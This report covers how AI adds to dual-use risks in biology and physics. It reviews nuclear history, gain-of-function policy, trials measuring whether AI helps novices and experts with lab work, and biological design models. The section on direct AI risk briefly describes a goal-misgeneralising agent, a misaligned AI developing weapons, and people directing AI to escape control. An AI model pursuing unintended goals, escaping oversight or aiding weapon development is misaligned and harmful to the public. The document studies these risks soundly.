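# How AI adds to the risks of dual-use science in biology and physics

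## Dual-use science and the ways AI can add to its dangers

Dual-use research is research whose results can be used for both good and harm. Knowledge of how a virus enters human cells can lead to a vaccine or help someone make the virus more dangerous, and nuclear power stations and nuclear bombs rely on the same physics. Scientists and governments have argued over such work for most of a century. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now part of that argument because people can use it to learn a science, design molecules and carry out parts of the research. Amplified risk arises when AI makes harm through another science more likely or more severe. Direct AI risk comes from an AI system's own behaviour, above all from people losing control over it. Experts disagree about how large the amplified risk is and whether it should take priority over loss of control. Much of what they assume about dangerous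 knowledge comes from two older episodes, one in physics and one in biology.

### From fission to the bomb

In September 1933, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction while crossing a London street. If some element released more than one neutron for each one it absorbed, the reaction could sustain itself, and an atomic bomb might be possible. Szilard was little known in nuclear physics and, according to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, found little support for a research project.

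The element turned out to be uranium. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found that bombarding uranium with neutrons produced much lighter elements, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch recognised that the nucleus had split. The American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear energy chronology* shows how fast the news travelled. By 26 January 1939 physicists in Copenhagen, New York and Paris had confirmed fission by experiment. By April, teams in Paris and New York had found that each fission released two or three neutrons, enough for a chain reaction, and scientists in five countries, including Germany and the Soviet Union, had approached their governments. The first bomb test came on 16 July 1945, about six and a half years after the discovery.

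Szilard had tried to slow this down by asking colleagues to keep the neutron results secret. Enrico Fermi, who worked in the same building at Columbia University, favoured publication, and the effort largely collapsed when Frédéric Joliot-Curie, the head of the French team, refused to cooperate. Physicists' self-censorship became fairly complete only more than a year later, according to Physics Today's *Scientists with a secret*. Expert opinion was also a poor guide, since most scientists doubted through the summer of 1939 that a highly explosive chain reaction was possible.

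The knowledge that an atomic bomb might work crossed the Atlantic in weeks, but building the industrial plants to make one took years and the resources of a state. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, employed over 130,000 people, by the National Park Service's count.

### The oversight of risky biology

Biologists had formal rules much earlier in the life of their technology. Nearly fifty years ago the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, introduced guidelines for work that combines DNA from different sources, according to its *Request for Comment* (2026). The current dispute dates from 2011, when two NIH-funded projects on a dangerous animal virus brought the term "gain of function", meaning a change that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability, into public debate. Such changes often occur in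 nature, but the dispute is about researchers who induce them in pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) summarizes the arguments for and against this research. Supporters point out that viruses mutate constantly, that vaccines lose their effect as a result, and that scientists who know which changes to expect can watch for them and prepare. Critics reply that the research does not produce vaccines or treatments, that computer modelling could serve as well, and that a single accident or misuse could harm people across the world. They worry about both biosafety, which means protecting workers and the public from accidental exposure or release, and biosecurity, which means guarding dangerous materials and information against theft, loss and deliberate release.

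American policy has moved back and forth between these positions. ASPR's *History of Research Oversight Policies*, a chronology from the health department's preparedness office, begins with a 2012 policy that covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. In October 2014, after a series of safety incidents in government laboratories, the White House paused funding for selected projects. It replaced the pause with guidance for case-by-case review in 2017, though only the health department set up such a review. A broader policy followed in 2024, but President Trump ordered it revised or replaced in May 2025, the day before it was to take effect.

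The replacement, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from 20 July 2026 and bars federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in ways that could seriously harm society. If a project only might have that result, an independent body must review it before an agency can fund it. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move away from a limited list of pathogens towards the possible consequences of the work. This approach can cover organisms that nobody has made yet, which a list cannot, but it also leaves more to judgement. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the categories are so broad that a ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function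 research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The policy's important clause for AI permits purely computational research, including software that designs new forms of biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concern. A group of federal agencies will monitor the field. The policy applies once researchers propose to make or modify a dangerous agent, even if the idea came from software. In the older debate, critics offered computer modelling as the safe alternative to risky experiments, but AI has changed modelling more than any other part of biology.

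### Two kinds of AI system

A general-purpose model is an AI system, such as a chatbot, that works across many subjects and takes requests in ordinary language. Many of these models now work as agents, carrying out tasks with many steps and operating other software. A biological design model is a specialised system trained on biological data, such as protein structures, to predict or propose molecules or genomes. AlphaFold, which earned its creators at Google a Nobel Prize, predicts the shapes into which proteins fold. Google's AlphaProteo proposes proteins that do not exist in nature.

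Someone must still make and test a proposed molecule in a wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, and many proposals fail there. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis with over 100 expert contributors, adds that the boundary between general-purpose and specialised AI is fading, because general-purpose agents can operate specialised tools for people who could not run them alone. Few studies have examined how much this helps such people in practice. Most biological AI tools are also open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and alter, so developers cannot recall them after release.

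### Three mechanisms

AI may let more people gain expertise. Until now, anyone who wanted to cause mass harm through biology has needed years of training, partly to gain tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A general-purpose model can gather scattered information, fit it to the user's situation and help work out why a procedure failed. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people do a task with AI than with other resources, usually the internet. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, signed an open letter warning of a "real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons "will meaningfully erode" (quoted in Nextgov, *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers*, 2026). Sceptics answer that a novice would still have to acquire equipment,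 obtain controlled materials and carry out difficult work by hand. The two sides disagree about what has been holding attackers back. Expert advice from AI matters much more if attackers have lacked knowledge than if they have lacked materials or manual skill. Trials of uplift have so far given mixed results.

AI gives stronger tools to people who already have expertise. The worry here is more about how much harm a capable person could do than about how many people could do harm. A trained biologist with a design model can consider far more candidates, perhaps including some that no one would have thought of. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that sophisticated actors could eventually use such models to make dangerous pathogens worse. The high failure rate of AI designs offers limited reassurance because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, testing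 a machine's proposals is much quicker than devising them by hand, so research can speed up even when most of the proposals are useless.

AI may also speed up science as a whole, which could be dangerous even if nobody sets out to misuse AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. Vaccines and detection methods would also arrive sooner, so the outcome depends on the offence–defence balance, meaning how easy it is to cause a given harm compared with preventing it. Defences could fall behind because a discovery can be dangerous as soon as a few people understand it, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and distributed. Rules tend to lag as well. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) describes scientific advance as already often too fast for regulators,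 and notes that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use work. Governments had six and a half years between the discovery of fission and the first atomic weapon, and by the end of that time they still had no system of international control.

### Attacks, accidents and arms races

How much each of these mechanisms helps potential attackers depends on their skills and resources. Novices are the most numerous and the least able, so they have the most to gain from expert advice. A group with some scientific training and money might use AI to get past particular obstacles or to attempt something more ambitious. States already have laboratories and specialists, so a chatbot that explains textbook biology would help them little, but better design tools and faster research could help them a lot.

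There is no consensus on which of these actors deserves the most concern. 80,000 Hours thinks terrorists and rogue states are less likely than major powers to have AI that could create new weapons of mass destruction, because large companies and leading governments will probably control the most capable systems. Theft or open-weight release could change that. Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or makes existing experts more efficient. The answer affects which safeguards are useful, since a filter that blocks a beginner's questions may do nothing to stop a government with its own models.

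Dual-use research can cause harm through laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. The Congressional Research Service notes that experiments can make a virus more dangerous even when researchers don't intend this, and the unresolved dispute over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory has kept the possibility of an accident at the centre of American policy. AI could plausibly raise the danger by increasing the number of experiments or by drawing in people with less safety training. It could also reduce the danger where a computer prediction makes a hazardous experiment unnecessary.

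In an arms race, states can do damage while each believes it is acting defensively. Szilard and six colleagues argued in the Franck Report of June 1945 that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon would set off an arms race that only international control could stop. With AI, an arms race might start before any new weapon exists. According to research from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited by 80,000 Hours, one state's belief that a rival has gained new capabilities can be enough to upset the balance of nuclear deterrence. 80,000 Hours suspects that the same holds for biological weapons, though this extends the nuclear argument and has less evidence behind it.

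### Where amplified risk meets direct AI risk

In all these cases, the AI may work exactly as its developers designed it. Direct AI risk, by contrast, usually starts from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. This can happen because developers train a model on examples and rewards instead of specifying its aims directly, and the model can learn the wrong aim. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The more serious concern is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible.

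In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei separates direct AI risk from amplified risk by imagining that a country of 50 million geniuses has suddenly appeared. The country might have dangerous intentions of its own. But even if its citizens did whatever they were told, terrorists could hire them as mercenaries, and the pace of their inventions could destabilise the world even if no one hired them for anything violent. Perfect obedience would therefore remove much of the direct AI risk but leave the amplified risk in place, and might even increase it, since an obedient system is also useful to an attacker.

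Misuse and misalignment overlap when a misaligned AI system itself misuses a dangerous technology. A 2023 survey of AI researchers, which 80,000 Hours cites, included a scenario in which a powerful AI with the wrong goals "develops and uses powerful weapons". Misalignment is then the cause, and biology or physics provides the means. A person might also deliberately direct an AI system to escape human control, in which case the misuse comes first. Anyone who adds up or ranks the two risks has to decide where to count such cases. Stricter control of dangerous materials or better defence against epidemics helps whether the attacker is a person or an AI, but training a model to follow instructions does little against a person who gives it harmful ones.

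### Why biology dominates the debate

Unlike a bomb, which does its damage once, a pathogen multiplies and spreads, often before anyone notices, so a small release can grow with no further effort from whoever caused it. This is the main reason 80,000 Hours ranks biological weapons ahead of other technologies that AI might make more dangerous. It also means an accident could do as much harm as an attack. Most states have a reason for restraint, since an epidemic may spread back to the country that started it, but a group that wants indiscriminate destruction may not care.

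Biology and physics also differ in the materials that weapons require. Nuclear weapons need special materials that take large industrial plants to produce, and better advice does little to lower that barrier. Biology has no material barrier that large, because hospitals, universities and companies use much of the same equipment and many of the same supplies every day, and living material can reproduce. Public safety in biology therefore depends more on few people having the necessary knowledge and skill, and AI might spread both.

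Biology is prominent partly because of AI companies' own tests. In 2025 several leading developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Chemical risks have received less testing, according to Bengio and colleagues, so having fewer findings about them is weak evidence that they are smaller than biological risks.

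## What trials show about AI help for novices and scientists

Anthropic added safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model in 2025 as a precaution because test scores were rising, according to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Those scores did not rule out that AI helps novices, but they did not measure how much it helps. To measure that, researchers give AI to some people, withhold it from others and compare what the two groups accomplish.

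### Why a high score is not uplift

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to compare AI models with each other and with human experts. One of the best known in biology is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio designed to measure how well a model solves practical laboratory problems. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on it, even though they were answering questions in their own specialities. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, developers could cite benchmarks as evidence of low risk as long as models did worse than experts. Models now beat experts on most biology benchmarks, so developers can no longer make that argument, but a high score doesn't prove that the risk is high.

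Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many benchmark tasks have also become too easy to be informative, but that models are still improving on a group of difficult tasks that may matter more for real-world risks.

Newer benchmarks come closer to everyday laboratory work. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories, gave AI agents the evidence the scientists had at the time, and asked the agents to commit to a next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what each laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge but had failed to apply it. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced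 100 routine tasks in reading raw experimental data because, according to its *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, older benchmarks rely on images chosen for scientific papers and may miss the ambiguity of ordinary results.

All these tests measure what a model can do on its own. Uplift is how much better people do with a model than without it, so it also depends on what they ask, whether they notice mistakes and whether they can carry out the advice. A model could answer every question correctly and still provide no uplift if its users could have found the same answers with a search engine.

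### How an uplift trial works

In an uplift trial, at least two groups attempt the same tasks. One group can use AI, and a control group usually has only the internet. The organisers should assign people to the groups at random, so that talent and motivation are similar on average and any difference in results probably comes from the AI. Participants will always know whether they have a chatbot, but the people who judge their work should not know who had one.

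Researchers also have to define success in advance, because otherwise they could pick whichever measure gives the most striking result. The most realistic measure is completing a whole chain of tasks, but few beginners get that far. Success on a single task is easier to detect but less meaningful. In many trials, experts grade a written plan and no laboratory work is done, which is cheap and quick but can't show whether the plan would work.

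Trials with more participants have more statistical power, which is the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Suppose each group has 75 people. If AI doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, 30 people succeed instead of 15, and luck would rarely produce such a large gap. If AI doubles the rate from 4% to 8%, six people succeed instead of three, which could easily happen by luck. A trial in which nearly everyone fails can therefore miss a large effect, and "no significant difference" may only mean that there were too few successes to compare.

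The first well-known trials assessed written work. In a 2024 study, the research organisation RAND had teams plan a hypothetical biological attack with or without AI, and found no significant difference between the two groups' plans. OpenAI ran a similar comparison with 50 PhD-level biologists and 50 students. Access to GPT-4 raised the biologists' accuracy scores by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither increase was statistically significant. These studies are now mostly of historical interest, since the models they tested are far weaker than current ones.

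### The Active Site trial

The largest wet-lab trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, and about half were from biological fields. In the trial, 77 participants worked with AI and the internet, and 76 had only the internet (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026).

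Participants attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks, which ranged from measuring small volumes of liquid to growing cells and assembling DNA. Three tasks formed a core sequence that modelled laboratory work with viruses. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory and stated the goal of each task, but gave no instructions beyond safety training. Participants had to find a method, pick out the right materials from an inventory that also contained irrelevant ones, and try again when they failed. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before the organisers assigned the groups, and the staff who assessed the work did not know which group it came from.

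Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the AI group about three times in four (P = 0.759). The trial therefore provided no evidence that AI helped novices complete the sequence.

However, the trial left open whether AI helped or hindered participants. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. So few people finished that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result substantially, as Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges.

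The organisers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for completion rates of about 19% with the internet and 40% with AI, a gap that about 75 people in each group would have been enough to detect. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% with the internet and 27% with AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, equivalent to a rise in the success rate from about 7% to 12%.

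Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this type, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and put the probability of any benefit at about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. The upper end of the interval is still useful to policymakers because it suggests that mid-2025 models did not make novices several times as likely to succeed at such tasks.

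AI seemed to help people get started and make progress. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the final step of assembling DNA.

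The way people used AI may partly explain the disappointing result. Unlike the experts who write benchmark questions, beginners often don't know the technical terms and can't recognise a bad answer. Participants sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet those who used AI most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Two in five never uploaded an image, though a picture can help a model diagnose a problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Over the weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the group without it increasingly believed that it would have helped.

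METR reports that the result surprised most specialists and forecasters, and that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the estimates of respondents who saw the result and one another's forecasts also moved closer together.

### Wrong advice as well as unpractised hands

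Some readers thought the trial confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which a chatbot can't supply. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough. In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of the participants' AI conversations and laboratory notebooks. It at least partly supports the second explanation.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) focuses on the DNA task. Before doing any practical work, participants had to decide which of the supplied materials to combine and how. A person can make that decision entirely at a computer, so it is the sort of problem where AI should help most.

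The decision caused more trouble than was apparent from the original figures. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 asked for the right ones but only 12 completed the task, so most of them seemed to have failed at the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many of the 56 had requested several options, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used a wrong combination in their final attempt, and another four used the right combination but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose choices could have worked, 12 succeeded.

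The success rate at the bench could therefore have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% the original figures implied. In the conversations, the models also frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already noticed that models often suggested the wrong materials, and the DNA task was the only one of the five in which the AI group succeeded less often than the internet group. Many novices failed because they had a bad plan, so their failures are weak evidence of whether they had the manual skill to carry out a good one.

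Lack of skill probably still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Those who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able, in which case better advice would have helped the others less than the 41% success rate suggests. The recount covers only the AI group on one task, so it doesn't show whether people with accurate advice would have outperformed people with the internet.

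Rodriguez and colleagues add that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and respond better to badly written prompts. This is a good reason to expect more uplift in a new trial. But it is evidence only about the models' answers, and the Active Site trial showed that good answers in a test can be a poor guide to what beginners achieve. A novice may still leave out an important detail, misunderstand correct advice or ruin a well-planned experiment.

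### How much of a barrier tacit knowledge is

People use "tacit knowledge" for everything from holding a pipette steadily to sensing why an experiment has gone wrong. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that this broad usage makes the barrier to novices seem greater than it is. They group skills by how long they take to learn, based on the laboratory experience of SecureBio's scientists. A beginner can pick up basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a procedure reliably and recognise common failures takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years, and Jia and colleagues accept that this is a real obstacle for novices, but they worry that some dangerous work might not require that skill.

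Two experiments give some support to their view of basic skills. In 2024 Anthropic ran a small wet-lab pilot with eight people and simple procedures. It found no uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. In the Active Site trial, more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a chatbot. Hong and colleagues had expected that task to be much harder, because scientists usually learn it from a mentor.

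Jia and colleagues also cite the 7,500 students, some still at school, who enter an annual competition to engineer biological systems, and the 131,500 biology degrees that American institutions awarded in 2022. These numbers show that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but they are weaker evidence of what someone can do alone, since most students have teachers, tested procedures and colleagues who can spot a mistake. The participants in the Active Site trial had none of these, and about 94% failed to complete the core sequence.

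Beginners often fail at long procedures partly because they have to succeed at every step. If a person has a 50% chance of completing each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three is only 12.5%, so most beginners can fail even when no single task is especially difficult. For the same reason, a modest improvement at every stage could greatly increase the chance of overall success, as could more time to practise. Eight weeks of part-time work is a fair test of what novices can do quickly, but it is weaker evidence of what someone willing to spend a year could do.

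A general-purpose model could supply some of the judgement that beginners lack, but the agents tested by Reilly and colleagues were bad at choosing the next experiment. If AI improves at this, it will remove a barrier that even people who doubt the importance of tacit knowledge take seriously.

### Novices at a computer

AI makes a much larger difference when the whole task can be done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study by SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems. Some were multiple-choice questions, and others required hours of programming and analysis. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% CI: 2.63 to 6.87).

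In one part of the study, ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. In the other, 47 people with technical backgrounds did the longer computing tasks, usually one each, either with or without AI. They had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. Participants could consult several models and check one against another, as a real user might.

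*Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, points out that average accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so novices with AI still got most of the problems wrong. (Those rounded figures give a ratio of about 3.4, so the headline multiplier must come from a different calculation.) But the problems were very difficult. Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four of the eight problem sets, and novices with AI beat the experts on three of them. The experts could use the internet but not AI, and had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question.

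AI models working alone often did better than novices who were using them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that people were not using the models as effectively as they could, which suggests that uplift could grow as users become more skilled, even if the models don't improve. The result also shows that this kind of trial is close to an ordinary benchmark. When the task is to answer a question and the model's answer is correct, a novice can do well just by copying it, whereas in a wet lab the novice still has to carry out the experiment.

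Anthropic has found a similar benefit in planning exercises. In 2025 it gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon, and biodefence experts graded the plans. People who had Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored much higher than people who had only the internet, and their plans contained far fewer critical errors. This result differed markedly from RAND's earlier finding with a similar design. Anthropic calls such trials imperfect proxies because they leave out practical skill, persistence and access to materials.

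The studies by Scale AI and Active Site both used models from around the middle of 2025, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models can't explain why one found a large benefit and the other found little. According to the reanalysis, many participants in the Active Site trial went wrong on a problem they could have solved at a desk. The need for physical work, the most obvious explanation, may therefore not fully account for the difference. AI may help novices much less when they have to work out which question to ask than when a researcher has already written it down.

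### Trained biologists

People with scientific training are better able to use AI, because they can ask precise questions and reject poor answers. The best evidence about them comes from system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and risks. The trials described in these documents have also mostly tested written work.

In a 2025 trial for the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, Anthropic found that PhD-level biologists with AI scored 1.97 times as high on a written virology task as those with only the internet. In a 2026 virology trial for Claude Mythos Preview, it counted an average of 4.3 critical errors in the plans of biologists who had that model, 6.5 with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 11.6 with only the internet. But graders judged none of the plans fully workable, and a single remaining error can be enough to make an experiment fail.

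The newest results come from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted at length in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Teams of experts used the model on two research scenarios. Graders estimated that the teams' reports would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, up from 8.4 days for reports written with Claude Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in the other said they could not have completed the task in the 16 hours available without AI.

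Those figures are estimates of what would have happened without AI, and people can be poor judges of that. In the Active Site trial, the participants without AI were the most optimistic about it by the end. The quality of the work was also uneven. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original an idea was or cited only loosely relevant research. Anthropic concluded that the model was highly capable at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

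Anthropic uses such results to assess whether its models have reached either of two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of these kinds. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached only the lower threshold. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company treats Claude Opus 5.5 the same way because that model had not overcome several of the weaknesses that kept Mythos 5.1 below the higher threshold.

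Anthropic has therefore gone further than in 2025, when it said only that it could not rule out its models helping such people. No published wet-lab trial supports its judgement, though the Active Site trial, which tested models more than a year older, does not contradict it. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of the higher threshold, but complains that Anthropic has not said clearly what result would cross it. He also doubts that the current method would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

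OpenAI's latest tests are even harder to interpret as uplift. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes three of them: predicting the results of unpublished experiments, developing new computational methods, and carrying out a simulated laboratory workflow. These abilities could be valuable to a scientist, but all three tests assess the model by itself and don't compare people who have it with people who don't.

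Scientists' experience of AI at work fits the pattern in the trials. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a 2026 study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### The trials that nobody has run

By early December 2026, nobody had published a large wet-lab trial of that year's models. The Active Site trial remains the best evidence about novices in a laboratory, but the models it tested are now several generations old. Repeating it with 2026 models and the same tasks would show how much of the earlier failure was due to bad advice. If novices made the right choices and still failed at the lab work, the case that they lacked tacit knowledge would be much stronger.

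A new trial would also need more participants or tasks that more people can finish. By a standard calculation, reliably detecting a rise in completion from 6% to 12% would take around 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had. A longer trial could also help by giving beginners time to recover from early mistakes. Hong and colleagues did not test whether participants could obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or join the separate tasks into one continuous project. Success in their trial would therefore not have shown that a novice could carry out the whole project alone.

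The most serious gap in the evidence is that no published wet-lab trial has compared trained biologists with and without AI, even though they may be the first to gain a dangerous level of ability. METR expects such trials to be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Dual-use experiments also need stricter oversight, which limits how closely a responsible trial can resemble the work that causes concern.

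Money is a smaller obstacle. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which METR says is comparable to the cost of developing a leading biology benchmark. It also took four people's full attention for more than a year. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and companies launched four new leading models during the trial. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using the results to check the faster tests companies run on each model. That would work only if a developer could tighten a model's safeguards after a worrying result, which rules out open-weight models.

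## Biological design models and automated laboratories

The uplift trials tested general-purpose models, which mostly give people explanations and advice. Biological design models raise a different concern, because they propose something for the user to make.

### What a design model learns and produces

Protein structure prediction is the best-known example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids fairly easily, but finding the shape by experiment can take months or years. Over several decades, they built the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the shapes they had found. The recent breakthroughs in prediction came from AI trained on that archive, according to *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory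 body in the United States.

During training, a model such as AlphaFold predicts the shape of a protein, and software compares the prediction with the measured shape and adjusts the model to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the model can predict the shapes of proteins whose shapes nobody has measured. In protein design, the user instead specifies a shape or function, and the model proposes a chain of amino acids that might have it.

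Other models learn from DNA sequences, which biologists write using four letters. Like a chatbot, such a model learns to predict what comes next in a sequence, so it can write new sequences one letter at a time. In *Governance strategies for biological AI*, Lu and Lewis give the example of Evo 2, which can design genomes up to the size of a bacterium's.

These outputs are only proposals. The National Academies contrast biology with chess and Go, where the rules are fully known and a program can improve by playing, without new data. Most of the rules of biology are unknown, so a design model has to learn patterns from examples. A sequence can fit those patterns and still fail in a living cell. Even a protein with the right shape may be unstable or stick to the wrong molecule. Lu and Lewis therefore expect every output to need extensive follow-up, usually in a laboratory. The test results can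 then help train the model, so designing, making, testing and analysing become a repeating cycle.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to forecast how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines and treatments, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field. Those forecasts would also interest someone who wanted a virus to escape immunity.

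### Wider access and a higher ceiling

*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023) introduced the contrast between spreading expertise and giving experts stronger tools. Sandbrink expected chatbots mainly to widen access and design models mainly to raise the ceiling, meaning the greatest harm a skilled user could cause.

Sandbrink worried about the ceiling for two main reasons. First, evolution may limit how dangerous natural pathogens become, and a designer might not face the same limits. Second, unpredictability has made biological weapons unattractive to states. American planners left the biological weapons of the 1960s out of their war plans partly because the weapons might have harmed friendly troops, and better design could weaken that reason for restraint. He called most of these risks speculative and wanted researchers to collect evidence about them.

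Sandbrink expected chatbots and biological design models to converge. A chatbot might let people operate design tools in plain language, or might eventually become better at design than the specialised tools. Many more people could then cause the greater harm that design models make possible. Governments would also find it harder to treat the two risks separately, using safeguards on chatbots for beginners and limits on design models for experts.

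By 2026 AI agents had begun to operate specialised biological software. In a RAND study, *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents on choosing and running such software. The agents could manage the initial steps, which could reduce the expertise a user needs. Lee and colleagues recommend testing whether agents can also produce good designs.

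Using a specialised tool normally means choosing the right one for the problem, preparing the data, typing commands and interpreting a technical result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* points out that an agent can take over much of this work without any advance in biology. The Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, also expects agents to help experts by combining several tools and searching through more possibilities. An agent with a design model could therefore both widen access and raise the ceiling on what experts can do. Sandbrink's distinction between these effects is still useful, but it no longer separates two kinds of AI system. Developers who test a chatbot and a design tool separately may miss what the two can do together.

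Running a tool is still much easier than using it well, and the agents that Reilly and colleagues tested were poor at choosing the next experiment. Until that changes, a trained biologist will probably get more out of an agent with design tools than a beginner will.

### AI-designed viruses that infect bacteria

On 6 August 2026 the journal *Science* published the first study in which an AI model wrote the complete genomes of working viruses. The researchers came from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California. Their viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria and are harmless to people. They could become an alternative to antibiotics for treating drug-resistant infections, which kill more than 35,000 people a year in the United States.

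Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* explains that a genome is much harder to design than a single gene because genes interact, and one mutation can make the whole virus fail. Length adds to the difficulty. Suppose a model has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a fatal mistake at each letter, independently of the others. It would complete a 1,000-letter gene successfully about 37% of the time, but a 5,400-letter genome less than 0.5% of the time. Real genomes tolerate many changes, so the actual odds are different, but the example shows why researchers began with one of the smallest genomes they could find.

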